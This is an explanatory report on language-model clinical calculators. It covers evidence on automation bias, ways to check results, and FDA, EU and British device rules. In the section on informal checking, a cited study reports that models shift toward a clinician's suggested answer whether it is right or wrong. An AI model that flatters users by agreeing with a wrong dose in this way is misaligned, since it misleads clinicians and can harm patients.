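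The family doctors' results show why these studies need a comparison group. In 38.8% of the cases where the AI was wrong, doctors who never saw its diagnosis made the same mistake. The rate was 17 percentage points higher among doctors who saw the diagnosis. That difference may be an effect of the advice, but with so few cases it could be chance. The assistant's manufacturer employs one of the study's authors.

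*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied a task that, like many calculators, involves a number and a cut-off. Pathology experts estimated a percentage from tissue images, and what mattered was whether it was above 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong AI advice moved a correct estimate across the cut-off, while correct advice fixed a wrong estimate in only 29. The 560 include assessments with correct advice, so wrong advice must have misled experts in more than 7% of the cases where it was given. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the errors larger.

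### Does a human in the loop make the tool safe?

Some evidence suggests that clinicians can check the result. In the dermatology study, the system's advice corrected 110 of the physicians' wrong answers and turned 23 right answers wrong, so it helped them overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which software could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests that the doctors didn't simply copy the report, but the trial did not test how they would respond to a wrong one.

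But doing better on average does not require catching nearly every dangerous error. Suppose a dose calculator gives 1,000 results a day, ten of them wrong. If doctors stop 83% of the wrong ones, as in the intensive care simulation, about two a day still reach patients. If they miss 78%, as the students did with faulty alerts, about eight do. For only one error to reach patients every ten days, doctors would have to catch 99%, and none of the groups in these experiments came close to that.

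Fixed limits can already block the errors that doctors catch most easily. After a maximum dose and a check of weight against age remove the absurd results, most of the remaining errors look like normal results.

Rare errors are even harder to catch. In the experiments, between 30% and 50% of the advice was typically wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. A doctor who uses a calculator with 99.9% accuracy 20 times a day will get a wrong result about once every 50 working days. By then, the doctor will have seen hundreds of correct results and will have little reason to keep checking.

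The intensive care doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, partly because experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis. If they stopped safe recommendations at the same rate when only one in 1,000 was unsafe, they would stop about 290 safe ones for every unsafe one they received, and no ward could work like that for long.

Using a second model as the checker has the same difficulty. In *CliniCIRCA*, an automatic checker and two clinicians reviewed the same timelines, in which about 4% of events were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.99 for correct events but only 0.67 for errors. A vendor that reported only overall agreement would hide the lower agreement on errors.

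Clinicians also overrule correct results. *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2025) asked 102 doctors to assess simulated patients' ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke. A general practitioner wrote accurate advice to imitate an AI tool, and three cardiologists reviewed it. This advice raised the share of correct assessments from 44% to 71%, but 29% were still wrong with the right answer on the screen. Some doctors commented that the tool didn't explain which risk factors it had counted, which a calculation trace would show.

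Recomputing a score by hand is not a dependable check either. *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores* found that 71% of nurses' scores were accurate before a hospital added a calculator to its record system, and 100% afterwards. A nurse who checked that calculator by hand would often have made a mistake and judged a correct result to be wrong.

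Many doctors check results informally. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors said they relied on their own knowledge, gut feeling, rereading and further questions to the model. A German trainee in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* observed that noticing an error takes some knowledge. Gut feeling won't distinguish a correct 15 mg from an incorrect 20 mg. Questioning the model is also risky. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that models shift toward the clinician's view whether it is right or wrong, so a doctor who asks "Shouldn't it be 20 mg?" may get agreement even if 20 mg is wrong.

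### The time a check takes

Many calculations are quick by hand, so a tool saves time only if checking its result is even quicker. In *Iterative User Interface Design for Automated Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score Calculator*, residents took an average of 62 seconds to work out a SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems. If a tool produced the score instantly and the doctor spent ten seconds checking each organ system against the record, the tool would save only about two seconds.

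Doctors have more time to check a result when the tool replaces a longer calculation. The review *Workload and workflow implications* cites a 2017 study in which a heart-risk score took 4 minutes 21 seconds without a built-in tool and 39 seconds with one. A doctor could spend a minute or two checking the inputs and still save time. In the Indonesian study, the saving was only 9 seconds per case, from 73 seconds to 64, and the 64 seconds included any checking the doctors did.

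A small trial of paperwork shows the same pattern. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 doctors in Kyoto either wrote documents themselves or corrected a model's drafts. Correcting drafts was about 59 seconds faster for discharge summaries, which took over seven minutes to write from scratch, but about 53 seconds slower for referral letters, which took under three. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both fit the idea that reviewing saves time only when the original task is long. If a vendor reports a large time saving on a short calculation, the hospital should ask how much checking the users did.

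### Making errors easier to see

Better interfaces can help, and the strongest evidence is for alerts. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts cut the share of errors that students missed from 49% to 8%. The students missed 55 wrong doses without alerts and 9 with correct ones. But with faulty alerts they missed 78% of errors, which shows what can happen when people assume that no alert means no error.

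Flags also lose their value if there are too many. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research on automation, notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid. If one result in 1,000 is wrong, and a flag catches 95% of wrong results but also marks 5% of correct ones, only about one flag in 50 points to a real error. It makes more sense to flag specific conflicts, such as two creatinine values that lead to different doses, than to flag anything that looks unusual.

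Highlighting the source of each input makes checking faster. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians with source-linked summaries often reviewed charts more quickly without losing accuracy. The 46 clinicians who tried Parambath and colleagues' click-to-inspect interface gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100, but the study did not measure whether they caught more errors. Participants in workshops for *EndoExtract* (2026), which extracts data from ultrasound reports, worried that highlights would encourage users to skim and miss mistakes.

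According to *Trusting the Tool*, people also rely less on a recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations help when checking an answer is easier than working it out, as when comparing a creatinine with a laboratory report. Deciding first only partly prevents over-reliance, since the intensive care doctors and the dermatologists all committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and some still accepted wrong advice.

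A "confirm" button is an even weaker check, because a doctor can press it without looking. A dose calculator could instead have the doctor enter the current creatinine from the laboratory screen before it displays its own value, which makes the check independent in the way HSIB recommends for nurses. This takes a few seconds, so the system should request only inputs that could plausibly change the dose. If the system had picked up last year's creatinine of 0.8 and the doctor entered the current 1.2, the code could hold the order until someone resolved the difference.

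## United States rules on calculators and decision support

In the United States, a calculator is less likely to count as a medical device under the law if clinicians can check its result. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a device, but in December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision-support software for health professionals, partly on the condition that they can review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption sets no minimum accuracy.

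### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that law. The agency published this guidance on January 6 and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. A software function is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
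2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the decision does not rest mainly on the software.

The criteria are law, but the guidance that interprets them is not binding. The FDA applies the criteria to each function separately, so some calculators in a chatbot can be devices while others are not. After public comment, the health secretary can bring an exempt function back under device law if it is likely to cause serious harm.

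The first two criteria concern inputs, and most calculator inputs pass. A creatinine result in the record is medical information, whereas a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and the boundary is unclear from its examples. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several fluids can be exempt, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from troponin tests over 24 hours is a device. So is software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rates and oxygen levels, even if it takes them from the electronic record. A language model that only reads the record can therefore fail the first criterion.

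### When there is only one recommendation

Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts a list of options but not a specific directive. This is awkward for calculators, which normally return one number. Under a policy the agency added in January, it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that predicts the long-term risk of cardiovascular events, estimates mortality a year after a lung transplant, or suggests a particular antibiotic.

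FDA answered questions about the policy at a town hall in March, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director at the agency, confirmed that the policy covers a single risk score when giving one score is clinically appropriate.

This policy gives developers less security than the exemption does, because the software is still legally a device and the FDA could end the policy by revising its guidance, without an act of Congress. Developers who are unsure of a product's status can ask the agency for a determination.

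The guidance does not define when only one option is appropriate. The rivaroxaban label gives one dose for a creatinine clearance of 36.6 mL/min, so 15 mg seems to be the only appropriate option there. A single number is harder to defend for an opioid conversion, because conversion tables disagree and clinicians commonly reduce the result by varying amounts. A calculator that named its table and showed the resulting range of doses would fit the third criterion better.

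### What independent review requires

The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the recommendation. The agency also expects automation bias to increase under time pressure. Until January, it counted urgency against software under the third criterion as well.

The guidance gives no time limit. It treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device, but Deoras said that predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily make software a device. The classification depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the prediction before acting.

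For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling provide:

- the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results;
- relevant facts about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

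A calculation trace supplies most of the last item and part of the second. The manufacturer would have to add the general information, such as which patients it tested the system on and how often the model misread their records.

Using a language model doesn't rule out the exemption. Deoras said that such software may meet the fourth criterion if it gives the professional enough information to review the recommendation independently. Manufacturers can more easily argue this for tool-based calculation, because they can describe fixed code exactly. When a model calculates from memory, the steps it writes out may not be the ones it used.

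The guidance also describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The tool counts as a device partly because it does not adequately disclose which information from the record it considered. A model that read a whole chart and returned only a score would have the same problem.

The fourth criterion depends on what the software enables clinicians to do, but the FDA asks for little evidence that clinicians actually do it. According to the guidance, developers may need usability tests, but Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations for these tests. A display could therefore satisfy the FDA even if busy doctors rarely read it, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this may happen.

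The manufacturer should describe its validation results, but the results don't have to meet any particular threshold. A well-explained calculator that errs in 3% of cases could be exempt, even though an opaque one that errs in 0.1% would be a device.

### Applying the criteria to calculators

No FDA example exactly matches the tools in this table, so the likely status of each is an inference from the agency's reasoning.

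| Tool | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke-risk score (CHA2DS2-VASc) from notes, for a doctor | Device requirements not enforced | One score, no urgency |
| Severity score for a daily intensive-care review | Depends on the data | Hourly measurements may be a pattern |
| Severity score that sets off a sepsis alarm | Regulated device | Urgent decision |
| Rivaroxaban dose from the label, for a doctor | Exempt, or requirements not enforced | Follows the approved label |
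| Insulin dose for a patient | Regulated device | The user is not a professional |

CHA2DS2-VASc estimates a long-term risk, so the doctor has time to check which diagnoses the system found in the notes. A doctor treating a stroke in progress has less time, and the FDA regards software as a device if it uses a radiologist's scan score to decide whether to start a drug for a suspected stroke. Software that reads the ECG trace to diagnose atrial fibrillation is also a device, but software may take the diagnosis from a written report. If it then gave the doctor a prioritized list of treatments, it would meet the third criterion outright, without needing the single-recommendation policy.

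For an intensive-care score, the source of the data matters more. Deoras said that the patient population alone does not make software a device. But APACHE II and SOFA use the worst values over a period, and a system that searches hourly measurements for those values resembles the FDA's deterioration example. A system that uses a few results from the morning round has a better case for not being a device. If the score is meant to trigger immediate treatment, the software fails the fourth criterion wherever the data come from.

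None of the guidance's examples is a dose calculator for clinicians. The closest example, which can be exempt, is software that recommends how to use a prescription drug in line with its current label. The rivaroxaban calculator fits that description only if it follows the label, so a version that used adjusted weight instead of actual weight would not fit. A dose calculator for resuscitations would probably be a device, since clinicians would not have time to review how it calculated the dose.

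Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers cannot use the exemption. The FDA's example is software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose from the patient's carbohydrates, glucose and planned activity. It fails the third criterion because its user is a patient or caregiver, and the fourth because the decision is urgent, so it might well be a device even if a nurse used it.

### Simple calculators in routine use

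In its older *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, the FDA states that it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that performs simple calculations clinicians routinely use. Examples include body-mass index, mean arterial pressure, the Glasgow Coma Scale, the Apgar score for newborns and a delivery-date estimator. The FDA reasons that these tools work much like a paper chart or an ordinary calculator. The 2026 guidance leaves the FDA's existing digital health policies in force.

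A web page where a nurse types in height and weight clearly qualifies under the policy. A language model that finds the height in a note does something no paper chart can do, and can take the wrong value without anyone noticing. The policy does not address this extraction step. A developer who relied on the policy for a whole language-model calculator would be assuming that a simple formula makes the entire system simple.

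### Drug-dose calculators as devices

The FDA gives regulated drug-dose calculators the product code NDC and puts them in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. The regulation that covers them is called "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", and its definition mentions only lung function. Manufacturers usually bring these calculators to market through the 510(k) process.

A company can use an earlier version of the same software as the existing product for comparison. Amalgam Rx's *510(k) Summary* (2024) compares the company's insulin calculator, iSage Rx, with its predecessor of the same name. Review can take only nine weeks. FDA records show that the agency received Medtronic's application for the MiniMed Go app on November 6, 2025, and cleared it as a drug-dose calculator on January 8, 2026.

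Insulin calculators that use readings from continuous glucose monitors fall under the insulin therapy adjustment rule and have a separate class II code, QRX. Because the FDA treats the readings as a pattern, these calculators remain devices even if only doctors see the results.

Some newer insulin software advises patients without a doctor approving each change. In September 2026 the FDA cleared MODI, an app that uses glucose-monitor data to adjust doses for people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as the first mobile app to deliver such adjustments autonomously and directly to these patients.

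### UpDoc and the evidence for its clearance

FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on December 23, 2025 (FDA, 2025). FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the app under the code NDC. Patients can report their glucose, meals, insulin doses and symptoms by voice or chat, and the app tells them how much insulin to take.

The FDA's public summary describes a "Conversation Service" that talks to patients and a separate "Clinical Service", but it does not mention a language model. UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance in June and described the product as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

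*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by the consultancy Innolitics, cites an UpDoc patent in which a language model collects specific values from the conversation and a clinical algorithm sets the dose. UpDoc therefore probably uses a language model to talk to patients, although the FDA's summary doesn't confirm this. Nothing in the summary suggests that a language model calculates the dose.

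The dose comes from rules that a health professional sets in advance, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the glucose target. By default, no adjustment can exceed 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The design resembles that of the Stanford smart-speaker trial.

The company did no clinical testing for the clearance. It submitted software tests under IEC 62304, cybersecurity tests, and studies of whether patients and professionals could use the product safely. The comparison product was d-Nav, an insulin calculator in which patients type in their readings or transfer them from a glucose meter.

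The summary gives no error rate for the conversation, which is where UpDoc differs most from d-Nav. If a patient reports a glucose reading of "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the mistake could contribute to a higher dose, because 115 mg/dL is within the example target range of 80 to 130 and 150 is above it. Averaging several readings would reduce the effect, and the 20% limit would stop a 30-unit dose from rising above 36 units in one step, but neither safeguard would reveal that the app had misheard the patient.

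The documents set stricter requirements for later changes. UpDoc has a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new application. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *UpDoc*, requires updated software to pass all its tests and make no unit-conversion errors. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

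These requirements are reasonable for fixed code, but the plan also allows new ways of entering data, including voice commands. An exact match between imported and typed readings doesn't show how accurately software interprets speech, so voice entry needs its own error rate.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose policy changes. The paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

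The paper would rate each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and the other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels of independence, which would apply to the rivaroxaban patient roughly as follows:

| Level | Example for the 78-year-old woman |
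|---|---|
| Information that does not direct action | The system displays her stroke risk |
| Information that directs action | It tells the doctor to prescribe 15 mg |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | It prepares the order, and the doctor approves it |
| Fully autonomous action | It places the order itself |

Information alone can be high-risk. The paper places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin near the high end of the risk scale and a suggestion to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy near the low end. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The paper may also rate functions for patients as more serious, because patients are less able to recognize a wrong answer.

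Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the probability of harm also depends on how often the calculator is wrong. Two calculators can fall in the same place on the grid even if one makes a hundred times as many errors, a difference Lenz leaves to testing.

Testing would have two stages, starting with benchmarks that do not involve patients. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is considering benchmarks because generative devices can have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. One of the ten proposed areas covers calculation, including doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values. Another covers repeated runs and reworded questions. The agency would test the finished product as users receive it, so a good score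 for the underlying model would not be enough.

The paper warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients. MedCalc-Bench is vulnerable to leakage because its answers are public, and it may not represent real patients because its notes are published case reports. A confidential test set drawn from hospital records would avoid both problems but cost much more to build.

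The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the paper lists five approaches:

- testing on past patients' data;
- running the system on current patients without showing its output to the people treating them;
- trials with actors playing patients;
- clinicians' assessments of real cases;
- prospective studies.

The second approach suits dose calculators especially well. A hospital could compare each calculated dose with the one a doctor ordered and have a pharmacist review the differences before the system affected any patient's care. This comparison would miss cases where the doctor and the system made the same mistake.

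### Monitoring as a substitute for earlier evidence

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Axios reported this possibility in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) on the day the paper came out. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of results, and checking for gradual changes in performance.

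Innolitics strongly favors the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells regulatory and engineering services to device developers, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its argument is persuasive for hosted language models, which can change after testing.

The argument is weaker for rare dosing errors. Suppose a system does 1,000 calculations a day and gets one of them wrong, and clinicians review ten at random each day. They would take about 100 days on average to find the first error, and by then the system would have produced about 100 wrong results. Repeating a large benchmark after every update would find many new faults sooner, but only if the benchmark included the kinds of patients those faults affect.

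Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after launch to fill some gaps in evidence, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept such data.

The paper also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer of a general-purpose model could give the FDA details about the model's training data, known failures and updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The company selling the calculator would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

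### Comments and the reported pilot

The comment period closed on October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. The commenters included patients, providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

The AMA, the largest US association of doctors, calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that other provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for testing, which is a separate question from who should pay when an error harms a patient. Few hospitals could assemble the thousands of checked records needed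 to show that errors are rare, and it would be wasteful for each of them to try.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the framework's two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that a framework badly calibrated in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the framework to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

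That last point could matter more for calculators than the details of the grid. If a stroke-risk calculator for doctors is exempt from device requirements, or the FDA does not enforce them, its developer may never have to run the proposed tests. The most demanding proposals would then apply mainly to tools for patients and urgent decisions, even though a doctor's calculator can make the same extraction errors.

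Reports in September 2026 described an FDA pilot for generative AI devices. Neither the agency's page for the discussion paper nor its August 18 press release mentions a pilot. The paper creates no new route to market, so developers still have to use the existing ones.

### No numerical accuracy threshold

No federal rule sets a minimum accuracy for clinical calculators in general. The insulin therapy adjustment rule requires only a "clinically acceptable" level of risk, and the FDA's percentages for glucose monitors apply to the sensor's readings. UpDoc's requirement for error-free unit conversion is part of its own change plan and does not bind other manufacturers.

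The discussion paper would not fill this gap in its current form. It asks for advice on sample sizes, and Lenz criticizes it for not explaining how developers should derive the requirements on which their acceptance criteria depend. A manufacturer of a dose calculator therefore has to propose and justify its own limit. The FDA can challenge that limit when it reviews a device, but it does not review exempt calculators.

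### Disclosure rules for health-record software

Separate federal rules cover decision support inside certified electronic health records. Since January 2025, the health department's HTI-1 rule has required developers of certified systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. The rule lists 31 items, including the tool's intended use, its training data, how the developer tested its validity and fairness, and how often the developer updates it.

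The rule's definition of a predictive tool covers software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. A language-model calculator that comes with the record system would probably fall under it, but a separate chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser would not, even if it did the same calculation. The rule requires developers to disclose how well a tool performs but doesn't require any particular level of performance.

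In December 2025 the department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. Developers' duties do not change unless the department finalizes the proposal. Either way, a hospital can require the same disclosures in its purchase contract. It can also require the figure most relevant to a calculator, which is the share of real records from which the calculator extracts every input correctly.

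## European and British rules

In the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. The rules don't exempt software whose results a clinician can check, so a stroke-risk calculator that avoids device requirements in the United States may need outside certification in Germany. Britain has kept an older version of the European rules, but its regulator considers whether the user can check the result.

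### The Snitem judgment

The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called Snitem after the French trade association that brought it with Philips France. France required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Snitem argued that some of these programs were medical devices that already carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and that France could not also require national certification.

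The Court considered software that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. It held that this purpose is specifically medical, so the software is a device for that function even though it never acts on the patient's body. Software that only stores or transmits data, or only displays the contraindications in a drug's leaflet, is not a device.

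The Court found support in European Commission guidelines that distinguish searching for existing information from creating medical information about a particular patient, for example by calculation. Looking up the Cockcroft–Gault formula is a search, but applying it to the 78-year-old woman's weight and creatinine creates new information about her. On that reasoning, almost any language-model calculator that a company offers for patient care is a medical device.

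If a product has several modules, only those that meet the definition of a medical device need the CE mark, and the manufacturer must identify the boundaries between modules. A company might therefore try to classify the part that reads the record as an administrative module outside device law. This would be hard to defend for a dose calculator, because the dose depends on the values that part supplies.

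Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe Snitem as the Court's first decision on stand-alone software. The Court was interpreting a directive that the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced in 2021. The MDR still relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose, but it adds prediction and prognosis to the list of medical purposes, which makes the status of risk scores clearer.

### Rule 11 and the class of a calculator

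The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. A separate provision covers software that monitors the body's functions, and all other software is in class I.

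A literal reading of Rule 11 would put many calculators in class III, including the one for rivaroxaban, because a wrong dose could lead to a fatal bleed or a disabling stroke. A very low error rate would not lower the class, as is also the case under IEC 62304.

National authorities apply the rule less strictly. Their joint body, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), explains the rule in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), or MDCG 2019-11, which is not legally binding. The group revised the guidance in June 2025, clarifying that it covers AI. The revision made no substantive changes, according to Sobande (2025) in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*.

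According to RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR*, the guidance classifies software by how much its information matters to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Software that directly determines treatment is in class III in a critical situation and class IIb in a serious one. Software that only guides the next step in a serious situation is in class IIa. The classes below are inferences from that scheme.

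| Calculator | Likely EU class | Outside review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index, shown without advice | Class I, or not a device | None |
| Stroke-risk score that guides treatment | IIa, or higher on a literal reading | A notified body audits the company and checks the files of sample products |
| Rivaroxaban dose | IIb, or III on a literal reading | The same for IIb, with closer sampling; for III, it checks this product's own file |

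A notified body is an independent organization, often a private company, that a member state has authorized to assess devices. For class I software, the manufacturer declares conformity itself. GMP Insiders' *MDCG 2019-11 Rev.1* notes that every class still needs full technical documentation, including a clinical evaluation and performance data.

For a calculator, the clinical evaluation has to cover the formula, the software and the patients. Published studies can show that a stroke score predicts strokes, but the manufacturer has to test whether its own product finds the right diagnoses in a hospital's notes. The MDR also requires software to be designed for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. A model that extracts a different creatinine value on each run would have trouble meeting that requirement, but the MDR does not specify how much variation is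 acceptable.

### What the AI Act would add

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A medical device falls into this group if it is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, and needs a notified body's assessment, which in practice means class IIa and above. A language-model calculator is an AI system under the Act even if fixed code does the arithmetic, unlike a conventional web calculator with rules written entirely by people.

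For the rivaroxaban calculator, the main additions would be:

- **Accuracy:** a level appropriate to the purpose, which the manufacturer must state in the instructions along with how it measured it;
- **Robustness:** resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as contradictory entries in a record;
- **Logging:** automatic records of events while the system runs, to which a calculation trace would contribute;
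- **Human oversight:** a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

The duty to state an accuracy level could be the most useful of these to a hospital, although the Act sets no minimum. A company could also choose a flattering measure, such as accuracy per input, unless the notified body insists on the share of patients who get the right dose. The oversight duty addresses a real problem but may not solve it. In the prescribing experiment, faulty alerts misled the students despite a warning.

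None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026), but the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744. The new date for devices is August 2, 2028, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. The Official Journal published the regulation on July 24, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes its passage.

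The device industry had hoped for an exemption as well as a delay. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, the amendment exempted machinery from direct application of the Act but gave medical devices no comparable exemption. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes the question as settled, and for now it is, but a separate reform could reopen it.

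On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed revising the device regulations. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* summarizes the proposed changes, which include relaxing the classification of certain devices and ending fixed five-year recertification. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a further proposal from the Commission's health department to take AI devices out of the high-risk rules altogether, though the Commission could later restore some of the duties.

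For calculators, the change in classification could matter as much as the explicit exemption. If a stroke-risk score moved from class IIa to class I, it would no longer need assessment by a notified body, so it would also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk group.

Baker McKenzie welcomes the idea of leaving AI devices to device law, which it thinks can handle them with specific guidance. It concedes that the AI Act is more explicit about bias and training-data quality. Germany's TÜV association warned in September against leaving AI devices to device law (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). Some of its members work as notified bodies, so they have a commercial interest in assessments.

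The revision is not yet law. On November 25, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on it in December. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept the Commission's text. The Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a final version. Until they do, a company planning a dose calculator has to prepare for both the MDR and the AI Act.

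### Britain's test of easy verification

Great Britain still classifies devices under rules taken from the directive that the EU has replaced, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has a one-page guide to calculators, *Appendix 2*. It states that many calculators meet the definition of a device, but not all of them need Britain's UKCA mark. This depends mainly on whether the intended user can easily verify the result.

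| Type of calculator | MHRA's example | Likely to be a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | ABCD², a stroke-risk score after a minor stroke | No |
| Simple calculation with a few variables | Parkland formula for fluids after burns | No |
| Longer calculation, possible on a basic calculator | Clearance of aminoglycoside antibiotics | Yes |
| Calculation that needs a scientific calculator | Complex cardiovascular risk scores | Yes |
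| Calculation from lookup tables the user cannot see | None given | Yes |

A calculator linked to a specific drug, such as the rivaroxaban tool, is likely to be a device however simple it is. A calculator that takes its data from an electronic record is also likely to be a device if the user cannot easily verify the data or the calculation.

When a tool works out a CHA2DS2-VASc score from notes, the addition is simple, but a doctor can verify the result only by seeing where each diagnosis came from. A good calculation trace might therefore keep the tool outside device law in Britain. The MHRA expects evidence from user studies that users can verify the calculation, which is stricter than the FDA's approach to its similar criterion.

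An older copy of the MHRA's main software guidance, *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*, applies the same idea to decision support. Software that only supplies reference information may not be a device, but software that performs a calculation may be one if the professional does not review the raw data. The guidance lists dose calculations among the functions that usually make software a device.

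### A dose calculator can be in the lowest class

Once a calculator counts as a device, the British rules are much more lenient than the EU's. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published in July for software that records consultations, sets out the relevant rules. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is in class IIa and needs certification by an outside body. This includes software that estimates a patient's probability of having a disease, if clinicians are meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. Most other software is in class I, and its manufacturer declares conformity without outside review.

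A rivaroxaban calculator does not diagnose disease, so it is probably in class I in Britain, but it would be in class IIb or III in the EU. It is odd that Britain requires outside review of a tool that helps to identify a disease but not of one that sets the dose of a dangerous drug.

The government is changing the rules, but this gap may remain. In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would update device classification and tighten the rules on misleading claims. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), software would generally stay in class I. LexBlog's *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (2026) notes that the draft appears to have no separate software rule equivalent to the EU's Rule 11. Latham & Watkins expects the regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and to take effect in June 2027, if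 Parliament approves them.

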